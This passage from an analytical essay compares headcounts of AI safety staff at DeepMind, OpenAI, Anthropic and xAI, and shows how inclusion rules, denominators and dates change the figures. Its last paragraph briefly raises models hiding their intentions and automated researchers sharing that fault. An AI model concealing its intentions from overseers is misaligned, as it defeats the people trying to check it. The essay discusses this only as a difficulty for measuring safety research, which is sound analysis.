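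Mentat also gives figures of about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. It treats both as part of the total but doesn't make clear whether they come from the column.

Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) repeats Olson's count but changes its meaning. It describes the people counted as everyone in the industry whose job is to stop AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, and its headline calls them all researchers. Olson's worries are broader, and her phrase "safety-oriented roles" could easily include staff whose work has nothing to do with catastrophic harm. Someone who read only the blog post would think the number came from a narrow inclusion rule.

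Anyone who quotes 373 should attribute it to Mentat's account of Olson and not call it a count of safety researchers.

| Count | Date | Labs | Who counts | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind staff member | August 2024 | DeepMind | AGI alignment and frontier safety teams | 30 to 50 |
| Kokotajlo, in Goldman | August 2024 | OpenAI | People working on the safety of AGI | About 16 |
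| McAleese | September 2025 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability | 85 FTE |
| Olson, as reported by Mentat | March 2026 | The same three and xAI | Full-time safety staff, not further defined | About 373 |

### From 85 to 373

The larger total is about 4.4 times the smaller. Some of the possible causes can be given rough sizes.

Adding xAI explains almost nothing. If it had three safety staff, the other labs had 370, and the ratio hardly changes.

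Growth explains somewhat more. McAleese found that technical staff across the field grew 21% a year, or 10% in six months. The labs may well have grown faster, since Anthropic's total staff grew by roughly 50% every six months between the end of 2024 and May 2026. If the safety teams at all three labs had kept pace, the count of 85 would have risen to about 128.

McAleese may also have missed some people. The reader's estimate of a 50 to 100% undercount is shaky for the reasons above, but the evidence from DeepMind also suggests an undercount, so the estimate is usable as a rough allowance.

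| Possible cause | Smaller allowance | Larger allowance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months of growth | × 1.1 | × 1.5 |
| People McAleese missed | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Adding xAI | × 1.01 | × 1.01 |
| What is left to explain | × 2.6 | × 1.4 |

The factors in each column multiply to the ratio of 4.4. On these guesses, the inclusion rule and any mistakes in Olson's count together made the total between 1.4 and 2.6 times as large. A different guess about growth would shift this wide range, but it would take fairly extreme assumptions to conclude that the rule had no effect.

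The counts for OpenAI are more direct evidence. McAleese lists 15 people there, and Mentat lists about 200. If Olson's total includes those 200, OpenAI accounts for about 185 of the 288 additional people. Anthropic and DeepMind would then have about 170 between them, compared with McAleese's 70, and growth and omissions could explain most of that smaller gap.

A research team is unlikely to have grown from 15 to 200 in six months, and Kokotajlo's count makes it harder to believe that McAleese missed more than a hundred alignment researchers. More likely, the two figures cover different jobs, since a count of everyone in a mixed department such as OpenAI's Safety Systems could easily reach 200. This explanation would be fairly convincing if the 200 came from a better source.

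The causes overlap, so they can't be fully separated. If an evaluator at Anthropic isn't among McAleese's 40, McAleese may have missed that person or decided they didn't qualify. His list gives only a total for each organisation, so nobody can check which. The effect of the date also depends on the rule. If a lab hired 30 trust-and-safety staff over the winter, its total would grow under a broad rule and stay the same under a narrow one. Olson's count may also include people whose titles were misleading, an error that tends to inflate counts of rare roles.

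To separate them, one analyst would have to code the same staff list, from a single date, under both rules. Without such a list, an invented example shows the effect of the rule more easily.

### One lab of 4,000 under five rules

A hypothetical lab has 4,000 employees, each working full time in one function. The analyst knows exactly what each person does, and only the inclusion rule changes.

| Functions the rule includes | People added | Total | Share of all staff |
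| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment and interpretability | 60 | 60 | 1.5% |
| The above, with evaluations and red-teaming | 30 | 90 | 2.25% |
| The above, with trust and safety | 120 | 210 | 5.25% |
| The above, with policy | 60 | 270 | 6.75% |
| The above, with security | 150 | 420 | 10.5% |

The broadest total is seven times the narrowest, so the choice of rule can produce a larger gap than the one between McAleese's and Olson's figures, even if nobody made a mistake. This doesn't prove that different rules caused their gap.

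The proportions are invented, but the security share isn't exaggerated. Anthropic put 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles in 2025. At that rate, the hypothetical lab would have 208 security staff instead of 150, and the broadest total would be 478, or 12% of employees.

The headcount depends far more on whether the rule includes security and trust and safety staff than on how it classifies evaluators. Whether an evaluator is a researcher or a technician is a difficult question, but the answer can only move the total between 60 and 90. A rule that includes only evaluators who design new tests would give a figure in between. Including trust and safety raises the total from 90 to 210, and including security adds another 150. An analyst with room for only one sentence about method should use it to say whether the total includes those two functions.

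Two analysts could publish the same total while disagreeing about most of the people in it. One might count alignment, interpretability, evaluation, red-teaming, and trust and safety staff as safety researchers and report 210. The other might count only the 60 alignment and interpretability staff from that list, then add 150 security staff on the grounds that a stolen model has no safeguards. That total is also 210, but only 60 people would be on both lists.

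The inclusion rule can also change which of two companies looks better, as in this comparison of the same lab with a rival that also employs 4,000 people.

| Functions the rule includes | First lab | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment and interpretability | 60 | 100 |
| The above, with evaluations and red-teaming | 90 | 140 |
| The above, with trust and safety | 210 | 200 |
| The above, with policy | 270 | 230 |
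| The above, with security | 420 | 320 |

The rival has two-thirds more alignment and interpretability staff, but it has the smaller headcount when the rule includes trust and safety. This might happen if the first lab had far more customers and therefore more abuse to deal with. A journalist who used the broadest rule would report that the first lab took safety more seriously, and a funder interested in alignment would conclude the opposite from the same two staff lists. Publishing a separate headcount for each of the five functions would give both the figures they needed.

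### What to divide by

If the first lab has 4,000 employees, including 800 research staff, its 60 alignment and interpretability researchers make up 7.5% of the research staff and 1.5% of the whole company. Both percentages are correct, but a critic who wants to show neglect will prefer the lower one, and the lab's press office will prefer the higher one.

If the lab hired 1,000 salespeople, the company-wide share would fall to 1.2% and the share of research staff would stay the same.

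Dividing by research staff only works if everyone in the numerator is also in the denominator. If all 30 evaluators and red-teamers belong to the research staff, then 90 out of 800, or about 11%, is a sensible figure. The broad count gives 420 out of 800, or 52.5%, which wrongly implies that most of the lab's researchers work on safety. Nearly all of the added people work outside research, so the broad count should be divided by the headcount of the whole company.

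Even a count of "research staff" can mislead when one company does other kinds of research. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that DeepMind does much more work unrelated to Gemini, its main family of models, than the other labs do, including work in the natural sciences. The comment was about published papers, but the same problem would affect a count of people. If 200 of the invented lab's 800 researchers studied subjects such as proteins and weather, excluding them would raise the safety share from 7.5% to 10%. Excluding such scientists is reasonable when comparing DeepMind with Anthropic, because they aren't making language models more capable, but not when measuring how DeepMind spends its research budget.

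A company's total headcount can be nearly as uncertain as its number of safety researchers. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish. Schons and colleagues found about 6,500 on LinkedIn. If about 200 employees worked on safety, their share would be 4.4% of 4,500 or 3.1% of 6,500, and it would fall to 2.5% if the company grew to 8,000 without adding safety staff.

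The total of 11,000 behind the 3.4% is also hard to reconcile with other sources. Subtracting OpenAI's 4,500 leaves 6,500 for the other three companies, yet Schons and colleagues counted as many people at DeepMind alone. Their LinkedIn totals for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic add up to about 15,000, and 373 would be 2.5% of that. Since Mentat reports "more than 11,000" and LinkedIn includes people who have left or exaggerated, the right total may be in between.

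The safety headcount and the total headcount should also come from the same date. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Dividing McAleese's estimate of 40 by 5,000 gives 0.8%, which is too low because the estimate is more than a year older than the total and the safety team has almost certainly grown since. Dividing by the 940 people Anthropic had at the end of 2024 gives 4.3%, which is too high.

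The number of safety researchers can rise while their share of research staff falls, if the other research staff grow faster. One of McAleese's readers thought that the number of capabilities researchers was rising by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. If the invented lab's 60 safety researchers grew by 21% a year and its other 740 research staff by 35%, it would have about 106 safety researchers after three years, but their share of the research staff would have fallen from 7.5% to 5.5%. The lab's claim that its safety team had grown by three-quarters and a critic's claim that safety had shrunk as a share of research staff would both be true.

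### Seniority, computing power, authority and AI researchers

McAleese's count gives Anthropic the largest technical safety staff of the three labs. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. They may be unrepresentative or wrong, but their view concerns what Anthropic is building and how fast, so they could hold it and still accept every figure in McAleese's list.

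A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as the person who chose the team's research direction. Productivity in research tends to be very uneven. Lotka's law, an old rule of thumb about scientific publishing, holds that the number of people who write n papers falls in proportion to a power of n. McAleese once fitted it to posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and got a power of about 2.3:

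number of people who write n posts = C / n^2.3

where C is the number who write just one. Among 60 people who posted at all, about 42 would write one post, 8 or 9 would write two, 3 would write three, and 6 would write four or more. If one of the last six left and the lab hired a beginner, the headcount wouldn't change. Posts are a crude measure, since a single good one can matter more than ten others, but that only makes the contributions more uneven.

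Computing power matters most when a shortage of it limits the research. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power, so its size overstated what it could do. DeepMind's safety staff wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that they had access to frontier models and substantial computing power, and that people were by far their biggest bottleneck. A recruitment notice is bound to emphasise the need for staff, but if this one is accurate, an additional researcher would have contributed more at DeepMind than at Superalignment, and headcount would be a better guide to DeepMind's effort than to Superalignment's.

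The same notice makes a good case that a team's authority can matter more than its size. The DeepMind team is small compared with Google, but it is responsible for a company-wide approach to AGI safety through a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. Its members argue that an action by Google will typically influence public policy more than the same action by a smaller lab. Thirty people who write the rules for a company of that size may reduce more risk than 200 people whose reports a product manager can ignore.

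Outsiders can see who wrote a policy more easily than who has authority over releases. They would want to know who can delay a launch, whether that person has ever done so, and whether anyone can overrule them. Those questions concern a handful of people, and a lab could give its head of safety a veto or take it away without changing any of the counts in this section.

AI systems now do part of the research, but headcounts exclude them. Shallow Review lists an engineering team for automated alignment research among DeepMind's safety teams, and Anthropic has an automated red-teaming system. If 10 people with such tools could run as many experiments as 60 did before, a lab might move the other 50 to product work and maintain its safety research, and its headcount would fall to 10. It might instead keep all 60 and run six times as many experiments, with no change in headcount.

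Capabilities researchers use the same kinds of tools, so the safety share of research staff might still be a fair guide if both groups gained equally, but capabilities researchers may gain more. An AI system can run many experiments quickly when a program can score the results, as it can for coding ability or successful jailbreaks. Research on whether a model is hiding its intentions is harder to automate, because nobody has a reliable way to score it and the system doing the work may have the same fault as the one under study. Safety staff could therefore remain a steady 7.5% of a lab's researchers while safety research became a smaller share of the lab's research.
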